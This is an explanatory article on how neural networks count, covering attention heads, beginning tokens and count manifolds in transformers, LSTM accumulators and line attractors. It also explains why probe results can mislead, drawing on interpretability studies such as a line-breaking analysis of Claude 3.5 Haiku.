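# How transformers keep track of counts, lengths and running positions

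## What does it mean for a neural network to keep a count?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next one. Many of these predictions depend on a number that isn't stated in the input, such as how many brackets are still open, how many items a list already has, or how many characters are in the current line. Researchers have studied the internals of trained networks to find out how they compute and store these numbers. Their findings for transformers look rather different from those for recurrent networks, an older design that processes a sequence one step at a time.

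A good first example is line breaking, which *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studied in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic. One prompt in the paper is a short passage with at most 50 characters per line. Its last line is "element with atomic number 13, also called", and the next word should be "aluminum". The line already has 42 characters. Adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the right prediction is a line break. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits because it brings the line to only 46 characters.

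A person sees this at a glance, but the model receives a list of integers, one per token, that don't indicate how many letters each token has. The text doesn't state the line limit either. The first line of the passage is 49 characters long, and the next word would have made it 53, so from that line alone the limit could be anything from 49 to 52. To place the line break, the model needs the length of each token, the number of characters since the last break, the width of the earlier lines and the space that remains.

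### Four kinds of count

These quantities behave differently, and a mechanism that computes one may be useless for another. The table shows how several of them change across the string "(()())", on a line with room for eight characters.

| Character | ( | ( | ) | ( | ) | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening brackets so far | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Position in the line | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
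| Bracket depth | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Characters remaining | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

A total count, such as the number of opening brackets so far, never goes down. Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, built a task around such a count. The network reads some number of demonstration tokens and then a trigger token, and it must produce the same number of response tokens before it stops. A running position is a total that starts again at every marker, as the character count does at every line break. Bracket depth is a difference, openings minus closings, so it can fall and return to an earlier value. Remaining length is also a difference, line width minus character count, but the line width comes from the lines above and the character count from the current one.

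### One state or many

A recurrent network keeps a single state vector and updates it as each token arrives. In the notation of Grant and colleagues,

$$h_{t+1} = f(h_t, x_t),$$

where $h_t$ is the state, $x_t$ the incoming token and $f$ the function that training has shaped. The network cannot look back at earlier tokens. Whatever it retains of them has to be in $h_t$, and so the obvious way for it to count is with an accumulator, an internal value to which it adds or from which it subtracts at each step.

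This design is slow to train, because step 500 has to wait for step 499. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer largely to get rid of that wait. A transformer keeps a separate vector for every token and updates all of them in parallel, through a fixed number of layers. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the update at layer $l$ for token $i$ as

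$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}.$$

Here $a_i^l$ is the output of the layer's attention part and $f_i^l$ the output of its feed-forward part. The layer only adds to the token's vector, which researchers call the residual stream. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, the stream at any depth is the sum of the token's initial vector and everything that earlier layers have written. What one layer writes stays there unless another layer cancels it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, so it has room for many quantities at once. If a transformer stores a count, it stores it somewhere in these vectors.

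Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information from one token to another. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head computes three smaller vectors from a token's residual stream: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The query of token $i$ and the key of an earlier token $j$ give a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j .$$

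In these formulas $d_k$ is the number of dimensions of a key, and $W_O$ is a learned matrix that maps the result back into the residual stream. The sums stop at $i$ because the causal mask hides later tokens, so that the model cannot use the text it has to predict. The weights are positive and sum to one, so the head returns a weighted average. An average over ten identical tokens equals an average over twenty, and any account of how attention counts has to explain how the model overcomes this limitation.

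Elhage and colleagues separate an attention head into two independent parts. The query-key part determines which tokens the head attends to, while the output-value part determines what information it takes from them and in which direction it writes the result to the residual stream. This is useful for counting because a head can use one set of weights to find the last line break and another to contribute an estimate of length.

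The feed-forward part works on each token's vector alone, so it can transform a count that attention has delivered but cannot gather one from other tokens. In the original transformer it computes $\max(0, xW_1 + b_1)W_2 + b_2$, with the same weights at every position. Normalization rescales the vectors to control their size. The original design normalized after each addition. In the later "pre-norm" design, which *Weight Patching* (2026) writes out, each part of a layer reads a normalized copy of the stream and adds its output to the stream itself. Rescaling removes most differences in vector length before the next layer reads them, so a network that stored a count only in a vector's length would have trouble using it.

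Beginning tokens and positional encodings also affect how a model can count. Many models put the same special beginning token (BOS) in front of every sequence. Every later token can attend to it, so a head can use it as a fixed reference whose share of attention shrinks as the number of relevant tokens grows. Positional encodings supply each token's place in the sequence, which attention scores would not otherwise reflect. Vaswani and colleagues added sines and cosines of each token's position to its initial vector, with wavelengths from $2\pi$ to $10000 \cdot 2\pi$. Many newer models use rotary encodings (RoPE), which rotate queries and keys by an angle that grows with position, and some experimental models have no positional encoding at all (NoPE). If every token counts as one item, the position is already the count and the model has little left to compute. Position does not give the count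 when only some tokens matter, nor does it give the number of characters, because tokens differ in length.

### Finding a count inside a network

The simplest tool is the linear probe. Researchers run the network on many inputs for which they know the true count $c$, record an activation vector $h$ each time, and fit $\hat{c} = w \cdot h + b$. If the fit is good on new inputs, the count can be read from the activations with a linear function. Principal component analysis (PCA), which needs no such fit, finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Researchers can apply it to the average activations for each count to see roughly how many dimensions the count occupies and what shape the averages form.

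With a probe, the researcher has to choose the quantity in advance, a limitation that *Probing Classifiers* (2021) stresses. Sparse features do not require that choice. A sparse autoencoder, one of the dictionary-learning methods that Rai and colleagues describe, learns to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Its training penalizes both reconstruction errors and the total strength of the active entries, which pushes most entries to zero on any given input. The researcher then looks at which inputs activate each direction. Gurnee and colleagues learned what to look for from sparse features. They report that their first attempts, using only probes and patching, went badly because they did not yet know to distinguish line width from character count, and they trained probes for mixtures of quantities that the model does not cleanly represent.

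Ablation and patching go beyond observation by interfering with the network while it runs. Ablation means removing a component or a direction, for instance by setting it to zero or to its average over many inputs, and checking whether performance suffers. Patching means replacing an activation with one from another input. If a vector holds the count that the network uses, then replacing the vector from a 42-character line with one from a 30-character line should make the network behave as though the longer line had 30 characters.

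Ablating an activation by replacing it with its average can give misleading results. Rai and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which the activations for different inputs lie around a circle. Their average is the centre, a point that the network never produces in normal use. Replacing an activation with this average removes information, but it also gives later layers an input unlike any from training, and any drop in performance may come from that unfamiliar input. Patching in a vector from a real input avoids the problem.

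### Why a readable count may be idle

Networks store a lot of information that they do not use. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) shows this with a property distributed at random across the inputs, so it could not help with the task. A probe could still decode the property from the trained network with accuracy well above chance.

Neurons or directions that track a count are not necessarily what the network uses to count. Grant and colleagues trained a recurrent network with 20 neurons in its hidden state and noticed two whose activity followed the count closely. When they copied the values of both neurons from one sequence into another, the network behaved as the transplanted count required in only 39.9% of trials, and its mistakes showed no consistent pattern. The count that the network used was spread over many neurons. In transformers trained on bracket sequences, *Dissociating Decodability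 and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) finds that a probe can read the bracket depth, yet removing the directions that the probe relies on has almost no effect on performance.

Probe accuracy can also be a poor guide to which tokens affect the answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines transformers that count objects in images. In the final layer, probes are accurate on the object tokens, but patching those tokens changes nothing. In the middle layers, probes recover little from the same tokens, yet patching them changes the answer. A successful patch shows that a token influences the answer, but not whether it holds the count or some intermediate signal used to produce it. Sparse features need the same scrutiny as probes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) notes that a feature that is easy to interpret is not guaranteed to have any effect. The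 evidence is persuasive when researchers read a particular number from the activations, change it to another and get the behaviour that belongs to the new number.

### Carried or recomputed, line or curve

Suppose a network does use a count. One can then ask how the count at each token comes about. Let $u_t$ be the contribution of token $t$: its length in characters, say, or $+1$ for an opening bracket and $-1$ for a closing one. The network could compute

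$$c_t = c_{t-1} + u_t \qquad \text{or} \qquad c_t = \sum_{i \le t} u_i .$$

The equation on the left describes a carried count, which starts from the number stored at the previous token. The sum on the right describes a recomputed count, which the network works out afresh from the earlier tokens. Both give the same results, so correct output can't show which one a network uses. To distinguish them, Grant and colleagues replace the stored state at one token with the state from a different sequence and let the network run on. If the network carries its count, later counts continue from the transplanted number, but if it recomputes, it uses the original sequence again at the next token and the transplant has little effect.

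A recurrent network has to carry its count forward from one token to the next, whereas a transformer can recompute the count at each token. Carrying a count forward in a transformer uses up layers, because a token at one layer can read only what earlier tokens held at the layer below. If token 2 needs the finished count from token 1, and token 3 needs the finished count from token 2, each step takes another layer, and a sequence soon has more tokens than the model has layers. Writing the count out as text avoids this limit, since the model can read its own output back in as new tokens.

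The vectors that store counts can lie on a straight line or a curve. On a straight line, the vector for count $c$ is $v(c) = a + c\,d$ for some fixed starting point $a$ and direction $d$, so each extra item moves the vector the same distance in the same direction. On a curve, the direction of movement changes as the count grows. Both shapes have an intrinsic dimension of one, because a single number is enough to locate a point on them. Gurnee and colleagues use "extrinsic dimension" for the number of dimensions a shape needs to fit in, which is one for a line, two for a circle and three for a helix. They found that the character counts from 1 to 150 in Claude 3.5 Haiku trace a curve, or count manifold, that lies mostly within six dimensions.

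A good linear probe does not rule out a curve. Take the helix

$$v(c) = (\cos \omega c,\ \sin \omega c,\ \beta c).$$

A probe that reads the third coordinate and divides by $\beta$ recovers the count perfectly, even though the vectors circle repeatedly as the count increases. Something similar happens in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where a linear probe explains 98.5% of the variance in the character count, but the model does not store the count along a line.

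The shape in which a network represents a count does not determine whether it carries the count forward or recomputes it at each token. Trained recurrent networks often carry a count along something close to a line, while the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku lies on a curve and comes from attention heads that look back towards the last line break. But a recurrent network could also carry its count on a circle, by turning its state through a fixed angle at every token. A transformer could recompute a count onto a line, because if all the value vectors in a head point along one direction, their weighted average does too. The two properties also need separate tests. Transplanting a state shows whether the network carries its count, whatever the shape, while a plot of principal components shows the shape but would look the same however the network arrived at the count.

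## How do trained recurrent networks count?

A recurrent network has to carry its count in its state. Most of the evidence on how trained networks do this comes from the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent design that keeps a separate memory vector $c_t$, the cell state, next to its hidden state $h_t$. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, write out its three gates and its update:

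$$f_t = \sigma(W^f x_t + U^f h_{t-1} + b^f), \quad i_t = \sigma(W^i x_t + U^i h_{t-1} + b^i), \quad o_t = \sigma(W^o x_t + U^o h_{t-1} + b^o)$$

$$\tilde{c}_t = \tanh(W^c x_t + U^c h_{t-1} + b^c), \qquad c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The matrices $W$ and $U$ and the vectors $b$ are learned, $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range between 0 and 1. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old cell state to keep. The input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the candidate $\tilde{c}_t$ to add, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the result to pass to the hidden state, which the output layer takes as input.

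A gate saturates when its input is so large, or so far below zero, that the sigmoid returns practically 1 or 0. With the forget and input gates both at 1, the update of a single cell becomes $c_t = c_{t-1} + \tilde{c}_t$. If the candidate is $+v$ for one symbol and $-v$ for another, the cell is an accumulator:

$$c_t = c_{t-1} + v \qquad \text{or} \qquad c_t = c_{t-1} - v .$$

The network can skip irrelevant tokens by closing the input gate and keeping the forget gate open, which leaves the count unchanged. Closing both gates resets the count to zero, which must happen at every line break if the count tracks position within a line.

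Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, set the weights of such a network by hand. The network has one unit and decides whether a string contains more a's than b's. All gates are set to $\sigma(50)$, which is practically 1, and the step $v$ is $\tanh(0.5)$, or about 0.462. The string "aaabb" produces the following values.

| Token | a | a | a | b | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
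| Added to the cell | +0.462 | +0.462 | +0.462 | −0.462 | −0.462 |
| Cell state | 0.462 | 0.924 | 1.386 | 0.924 | 0.462 |
| Hidden state | 0.432 | 0.728 | 0.882 | 0.728 | 0.432 |

The network outputs "yes" if the final hidden state is above 0.216, half its value for a count of one. Here it is 0.432, so the network correctly outputs "yes". One more b would have brought both values to zero.

The cell state changes by the same amount at every token, but the hidden state doesn't, because tanh flattens out. The hidden state would be 0.99981 at a count of 10 and 0.99992 at a count of 11. An output layer that reads only the hidden state can easily detect whether the count is zero but can hardly distinguish 10 from 11.

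### Why some designs count further than others

Older theorems show that recurrent networks can compute anything a general-purpose computer can, but they assume infinitely precise numbers and unlimited computing time. Weiss and colleagues study what these networks can compute with the finite precision of real hardware and one update per token. With unlimited precision, a network could fit an ever larger count between −1 and 1 by taking ever smaller steps, but on real hardware it eventually runs out of digits. One classic construction stores a stack of symbols in a single number by repeatedly dividing by four, and an ordinary 32-bit number has room for only about 15 symbols.

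The simple recurrent network, also called the Elman or vanilla RNN, computes $h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b)$. It can imitate a counter with $h_t = \tanh(h_{t-1} + w)$ as long as the step $w$ is tiny and the count stays in the nearly straight part of the tanh curve. Training can find a step small enough for the lengths in the training data, but a longer string pushes the state onto the flat part of the curve, where another item barely changes it.

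The gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM without a cell state, has a different obstacle. Its update is

$$h_t = z_t \odot h_{t-1} + (1 - z_t) \odot \tilde{h}_t ,$$

a weighted average of the old state and a candidate that itself lies between −1 and 1, so the state can never leave that range. The two weights also depend on each other. To keep the old count in full the GRU needs $z_t = 1$, and then nothing new can enter. It can still count up to some bound, but only by holding its gates at precise intermediate values. An LSTM counts with its gates at the extremes, where a sizeable error in a gate's input hardly changes its output, and Weiss and colleagues expect training to find and keep such a solution more easily.

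Networks that use the ReLU function, $\max(0, x)$, instead of tanh can also count without bound, because their values have no upper limit. The values can't go below zero, so these networks need one dimension for additions and another for subtractions, and they compare the two. They are hard to train because the error signals used in training tend to explode. In practice, even the LSTM's count has a limit, since a 32-bit floating-point number that grows by ones stops increasing at about 16.8 million, but that is far beyond the lengths in any of these experiments.

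Weiss and colleagues then trained ten-dimensional LSTMs and GRUs to recognize strings of the form $a^n b^n$ ($n$ a's followed by $n$ b's), with $n$ up to 100. The LSTM was still correct at $n = 256$. The GRU made errors inside its training range, accepting strings with one b too many from $n = 39$ on. On the harder form $a^n b^n c^n$, with $n$ up to 50 in training, the LSTM was reliable up to $n = 100$, while the GRU accepted a string of nine a's, ten b's and twelve c's. Plots of the LSTM's cell states show one dimension that rises through the a's and falls through the b's, and two such dimensions when it was trained on $a^n b^n c^n$. The GRU's plots show no clear counter.

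### Bracket depth in a single unit

In a string of the form $a^n b^n$, the count rises once and falls once, whereas bracket depth can change direction at any point. In *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting*, Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019) tested whether recurrent networks can track bracket depth. At every character, the network had to predict the full set of characters that could legally come next, and a string was scored as correct only if every prediction in it was right.

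The simplest language in these tests was the Dyck language with one bracket type (Dyck-1), where a closing bracket is legal exactly when the depth is above zero. In Shuffle-2 and Shuffle-6, two or six bracket types must each balance separately but can cross one another, as in "([)]". In Dyck-2, two bracket types must nest correctly. The networks were tiny, with three units for Dyck-1, four for Shuffle-2 and Dyck-2, and eight for Shuffle-6. They trained on strings of 2 to 50 characters. The table gives the median accuracy over ten runs on strings of 52 to 100 characters.

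| Language | Simple RNN | GRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1 | 7.19% | 84.38% | 100% |
| Shuffle-2 | 2.75% | 93.12% | 99.35% |
| Shuffle-6 | 0.15% | 85.14% | 98.14% |
| Dyck-2 | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.20% |

In an LSTM trained on Shuffle-6, which has six bracket types, six of the eight units each tracked the depth of a different type. An LSTM with a single hidden unit was enough for Dyck-1. Its cell state went up at each opening bracket and down at each closing one, much like Hao's hand-built counter, but with weights found by training. Two units were enough for Shuffle-2.

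Counters cannot solve Dyck-2, however many there are. The two depths are the same after "([" as after "[(", but the next closing bracket must be "]" in the first case and ")" in the second. The network therefore has to remember the order of the open brackets as well as their number. The best LSTM got 48.24% of the short Dyck-2 strings right and 1.46% of the long ones.

These accuracy figures are weaker evidence of precise counting than they may appear. In Dyck-1 and the shuffle languages, the network has to keep track of the exact depth, but its output depends only on whether each depth is zero, which is easy to test with a tanh readout. The longest test strings were also only twice as long as the longest training strings.

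### How learned counters go wrong

The LSTM of Weiss and colleagues begins to reject $a^n b^n$ and accept $a^n b^{n+1}$ once $n$ exceeds 256. They trace the error to gates that do not fully saturate, and give the example of a counter that adds 0.99 for each a and subtracts 0.98 for each b. After 100 of each, the counter stands at 1 instead of 0, and one extra b brings it almost to 0. The counter's design is correct, but its steps up and down are slightly unequal, so the error grows with length.

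A forget gate slightly below 1 causes a different problem. Write the counter as

$$c_t = \lambda c_{t-1} + u_t ,$$

where $u_t$ is the contribution of the current token. An ideal counter has $\lambda = 1$. If $\lambda$ is smaller, the counter leaks: after $k$ further tokens only a fraction $\lambda^k$ of a contribution remains. The usual measure of this is the time constant $\tau = 1 / |\ln \lambda|$, the number of tokens after which about 37% is left. With $\lambda = 0.99$ the time constant is roughly 100 tokens. Such a counter can never rise above 100, however many items it reads, because by then it loses as much at each step as it gains. It is also sensitive to order. Ten additions of 1 followed by ten subtractions leave it at −0.91, since the additions have had longer to fade.

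Leaking is different from saturation. In a simple RNN, saturation affects the stored value itself, but an LSTM's cell state can keep growing after its hidden state has flattened out. The cell state may therefore still hold the count when the output layer can no longer recover it from the hidden state.

In *Precision, Stability, and Generalization*, Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024) suspected that good test scores had hidden such faults. They trained networks on strings of up to 40 characters to give a single yes-or-no answer at the end of each string, and tested them on strings of 41 to 500 characters. They also varied how closely the wrong strings resembled the right ones. With random wrong strings, LSTMs averaged 99.28% on $a^n b^n c^n$. When the wrong strings were near misses, such as one a too few and one b too many, the average fell to 74.35%.

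Their most informative comparison is with LSTMs in which only the output layer was trained and the recurrent weights stayed at their random starting values. These networks scored 93.14% on the random wrong strings and 74.48% on the near misses. Training the recurrent weights did not improve the average score on the near misses, although the best of ten fully trained networks reached 87.49%. A high score on random wrong strings is therefore poor evidence that a network counts, because a network that has never learned to count can get most of them right.

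Dave and colleagues also plotted the states of an LSTM trained on Dyck-1. The cell state changed steadily through a run of opening brackets, as a counter's should, but the count collapsed at a closing bracket, and afterwards the cell and hidden states largely mirrored each other. The collapse doesn't look like slow drift, since accuracy held steady across test lengths from 41 to 500. Dave and colleagues blame the training objective, which rewards a useful hidden state at the end of the string but doesn't directly train the cell state to stay accurate. This may also explain much of the contrast with Suzgun and colleagues' results. Their networks had to predict correctly at every character, so they received an error signal whenever the depth went wrong. Neither group trained the same network both ways, which would settle the question.

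### Counters in networks trained on text

The networks described so far were trained on tasks that required only counting. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained LSTMs to predict the next character of ordinary text, including an edition of *War and Peace* with a line break about every 70 characters. They found a cell whose value starts high after each line break and falls slowly with each character until the next one. The task resembles the one Claude 3.5 Haiku performs, but it is easier in one respect, because the LSTM reads single characters. Every input therefore adds exactly one to the position, and the network has no token lengths to learn.

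The network's predictions suggest that it uses some signal of this kind. It predicted line breaks clearly better than a model that sees only the previous 20 characters, which are too few to show how long the line already is. But Karpathy and colleagues did not change the cell's value to see whether the line breaks moved, so its role remains a plausible guess. The cell also may not add or subtract anything. A cell that starts at 1 and keeps 98% of its value at each character falls to about 0.24 after 70 characters, and the output layer could use that decline as a timer. This leak would spoil a bracket counter, but it works here because the position moves in only one direction before it resets.

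Karpathy and colleagues also measured how often each forget gate was above 0.9. Several cells had gates that were nearly always above it, and they call these cells "nearly perfect integrators". But 0.9 is a low threshold for a counter. A gate at exactly 0.9 would keep less than a thousandth of a contribution after 70 characters, so the statistic includes very leaky counters as well as good ones. On source code, the LSTM's advantage in predicting a closing brace grew with the distance from the opening brace up to about 60 characters, then slowly shrank.

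Translation networks have another reason to track length, because they must decide when to end the output sentence. Suzgun and colleagues noticed that some units in their networks had learned to count the length of the input, and they point to similar counting in LSTM translation systems, which Shi, Knight and Yuret (2016) studied in *Why Neural Translations Are the Right Length*.

### Line attractors

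In most trained networks, no single unit is so easy to read. But a count spread over many units, as in the network of Grant and colleagues, can still occupy one dimension if the units change together. One way to find such a dimension is to look for fixed points, the states the network would stay in if it received no more input. These are states $h^*$ for which $h^* \approx F(h^*, 0)$, where $F$ is the network's update and 0 is an empty input. A line attractor is a line of fixed points. Inputs push the state along the line and it stays where they leave it, while any displacement away from the line shrinks quickly.

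Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues looked for this structure in networks that label reviews as positive or negative (*Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, 2019). They trained four types of recurrent network, including LSTMs, GRUs and simple RNNs, on three collections of reviews, and searched numerically for about 500 approximate fixed points in each network.

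Their main example is an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews. Two or three principal components captured about 90% of the variance in its hidden states, far more than in an untrained network. Without input, the trained network's state almost stopped changing within a few steps. The fixed points lay along a single curve, roughly in the direction that the output layer reads. Words like "amazing" moved the state towards one end and words like "horrible" towards the other, while neutral words hardly moved it.

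To measure how long the state remembers a word, Maheswaranathan and colleagues approximated the network near each fixed point by a linear system,

$$\Delta h_t = J^{\text{rec}} \Delta h_{t-1} + J^{\text{inp}} x_t ,$$

where $\Delta h$ is the distance from the fixed point and the two matrices $J$ hold the derivatives of the update with respect to the state and the input. Along each eigenvector of $J^{\text{rec}}$ this is the leaky counter from above, with the eigenvalue as $\lambda$. In the Yelp network the slowest direction had a time constant of about 1,000 tokens, the next two had about 100, and the rest faded faster. The average Yelp review is about 175 words long. By the end of it, the slowest direction would still hold about 84% of the effect of the first word, and a direction with a time constant of 100 would hold about 17%. The slowest direction also ran along the line of fixed points,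 as it should if the network adds up evidence there.

So these networks have a leaky accumulator that leaks slowly enough to keep a total over the length of a review. A GRU can do the task even though it cannot count without bound, because the line of fixed points only has to be long enough for a review, and a small error in the total rarely changes the classification. Maheswaranathan and colleagues conclude that in nearly all cases the network is essentially counting positive and negative words.

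This description is only approximate. The linear system predicts the next state with an error of around 10%, but the errors accumulate over a whole review, and it classifies much worse than the network it approximates. On Yelp, the LSTM reached 95.05% accuracy against 93.37% for a classifier that ignores word order, so the network probably uses some information about order, perhaps from phrases such as "not bad". On the IMDB film reviews, however, the classifier that ignores word order did better than all four recurrent designs. A follow-up, *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020), trained a GRU on an artificial version of the task in which "not" affects the next four steps. It again found a line of slow points with one direction that barely decays, as well as an effect specific to "not" that fades faster.

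### When one line is not enough

A network that keeps several totals needs several dimensions. The LSTM for $a^n b^n c^n$ used two and the one for Shuffle-6 used six. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which networks that sort text into $N$ categories gather evidence on a simplex of $N - 1$ dimensions (a line for two categories, a triangle for three, a tetrahedron for four). These networks still accumulate a separate quantity along each independent direction.

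Other recurrent networks work quite differently. One of the simple RNNs that Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained on Yelp reviews showed an unstable oscillation, which they describe as a different solution. Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) give a clearer example in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, where they trained GRUs to memorize and repeat a sequence of tokens. The smallest networks, with 48 or 64 units, distinguished positions by the magnitude of what they stored. Each position had its own scale, like a layer of an onion, and any straight direction through the state cut across several layers. Networks with 128 or more units stored each position in its own linear subspace, although Csordás and colleagues find these networks compatible with onion-like mechanisms too.

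The task is memorizing rather than counting, so it doesn't show that a recurrent network would ever store a running total this way. But it does show a weakness in most patching experiments, which swap activations along straight directions. In the small GRUs, such a swap would disturb several positions at once.

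## How can attention count when it averages instead of adding?

An attention head's weights always sum to one, so it averages values instead of adding them up as an LSTM's cell state does. If a head spreads its attention evenly over the string "aab", with a value of 1 for each a and 0 for each b, its output is 2/3, the share of a's. The string "aabaab" has twice as many a's but is also twice as long, so the output is still 2/3.

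Uneven attention doesn't help if the scores depend only on which token is which. Suppose every a gets the score $s_a$ and every b the score $s_b$. With $n_a$ a's and $n_b$ b's, the total weight on the a's is

$$\frac{n_a e^{s_a}}{n_a e^{s_a} + n_b e^{s_b}} = \frac{1}{1 + \frac{n_b}{n_a}\, e^{s_b - s_a}} ,$$

which depends on the ratio of b's to a's and not on how many there are of either. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, use this calculation to show that a transformer with neither positional encodings nor a causal mask gives "10" and "1100" identical representations at every layer. It can learn what proportion of the digits are ones, but not how many there are.

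### A beginning token as a fixed reference

A beginning token solves the problem because every string has exactly one, regardless of length. The table shows the shares when attention is spread evenly.

| String | Share of a's, no beginning token | Share of a's, with beginning token | Share of the beginning token | Ratio of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aab | 2/3 | 2/4 | 1/4 | 2 |
| aabaab | 4/6 | 4/7 | 1/7 | 4 |

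Suppose a head attends equally to $n$ ordinary tokens, $c$ of which are a's, and one reference token. The a's receive $c/(n+1)$ of the attention and the reference token receives $1/(n+1)$, so dividing the first share by the second gives $c$. Any token that occurs exactly once can serve as the reference. For a count within a line, it could be the last line break.

A head can also encode the count in a single number. If it gives the b's almost no weight and weights the a's and the beginning token equally, the beginning token's share of the attention is $1/(c+1)$. Each count gives a different share, but the gap between neighbouring counts shrinks quickly, from about 0.009 between counts of 9 and 10 to about 0.0001 between 99 and 100. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, 1/190 and 1/191 round to the same value. Several heads whose shares round at different points could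 together distinguish more counts, so 190 is not a fixed ceiling, but a transformer that counts this way still loses precision as the count grows.

For some tasks, such as checking whether a string has as many a's as b's, a network can compare their shares of the tokens instead of their counts. Counting a beginning token, both shares are 2/5 in "aabb", while in "aaabb" they are 3/6 and 2/6. Dividing both counts by the same number doesn't change which is larger, so the network doesn't have to undo the division. It still has to detect a small difference, since one extra a in a string of 1,000 tokens makes the shares differ by only about 0.001.

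### When counting is impossible

In *When Can Transformers Count to n?*, Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) generalize the "aabaab" example into an impossibility result. Repeating a sequence doubles every count but leaves every average unchanged, so they conclude that a transformer without positional encodings can't do any counting task if its inputs vary in length. It can still compute proportions.

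The stated result has only two conditions, variable length and no positional encodings, but the argument needs two more. There must be no beginning token, because a real input never contains two of them and so can't be an exact doubling of another input. If the transformer has more than one layer, there must also be no causal mask.

With the mask, the six tokens of "aabaab" compute the share of a's so far, which is 1, 1, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and 4/6. The last share equals the 2/3 at the end of "aab", so a single layer can't distinguish the two strings. But a second layer can average the results of the first, which gives about 0.81 for "aabaab" and 0.89 for "aab", so the mask does let some information about length through. It doesn't help distinguish "aaa" from "aaaaaa", because every token attends only to copies of itself and every average is the same at any depth.

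Even very simple positional encodings remove the obstacle. Yehudai and colleagues note that marking the last token is enough. The marked token then serves the same purpose as a beginning token, because there is only one of it and its share of attention indicates how many other tokens share the attention.

Barbero and colleagues also prove a weaker limit that applies to transformers with a causal mask and positional encodings. They compare a long sequence with the same sequence plus one more copy of its last token. If the influence of the positional encodings fades with distance, the final vectors for the two sequences become arbitrarily similar as the sequence grows. At some length the difference falls below the precision of the hardware, and the model must give the same count for both. The proof keeps the model's weights fixed and lets the length grow, so it doesn't predict the length at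 which a particular model fails.

Barbero and colleagues asked Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, to count the 1s in a string of 1s. Once the string had about 50, adding another made almost no difference to the model's final vector, at the limit of machine precision. With varied digits, the difference shrank more slowly. They also tested Gemini 1.5, a larger Google model from 2024, and its most frequent answer to long counting problems was 100. They suspect that it made a rough estimate and then chose a common number.

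### Comparing tokens or keeping an inventory

A count also has to be in a form that the rest of the network can use, and attention and the feed-forward part can divide the work of producing that form in different ways. *Counting in Small Transformers* (Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová, 2025) studies this with the histogram task, in which the network replaces each token with the number of times it occurs. For the input A B D D B B, the output should be 1 3 2 2 3 3. The main experiments use one-layer transformers without a causal mask or positional encodings, on sequences of ten tokens from an alphabet of 32.

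In relation-based counting, attention compares tokens by having each one attend to the tokens that match it and to the beginning token. If attention is sharp and the scores for both are equal, the three B's and the beginning token in the example divide the attention equally, so the beginning token's share at each B is 1/4. It is 1/3 at each D and 1/2 at the A. Whatever the letter, the feed-forward part only has to detect how much of the beginning token's vector is in the mix, and a single hidden neuron is enough for that.

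In inventory-based counting, attention mixes all the tokens evenly, and the feed-forward part picks out the right letter. In the example, the mix is 1/6 of A's vector, 3/6 of B's and 2/6 of D's. The feed-forward part has one hidden neuron for each letter of the alphabet. Each neuron measures how much of its letter is present, subtracts 1 and sets negative results to zero. At a B, the residual stream also contains the token's own vector, so the total for B is 1 + 3/6. After the subtraction, the B neuron outputs 3/6, while the A and D neurons output zero. The sequence length is fixed at six, so 3/6 means three B's. This method needs far more neurons than relation-based counting, because the feed-forward part has to store the whole alphabet.

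Without a beginning token, softmax rules out relation-based counting, which uses the same neuron for all letters. That neuron has to read a direction that all the letters share, but the attention weights sum to one, so the mix always contains exactly one unit of any shared direction, whatever the counts. The count is available only in directions specific to each letter, and reading those takes one neuron per letter. Behrens and colleagues show that a transformer without softmax can do relation-based counting with no beginning token, because its attention weights can add up to more than one.

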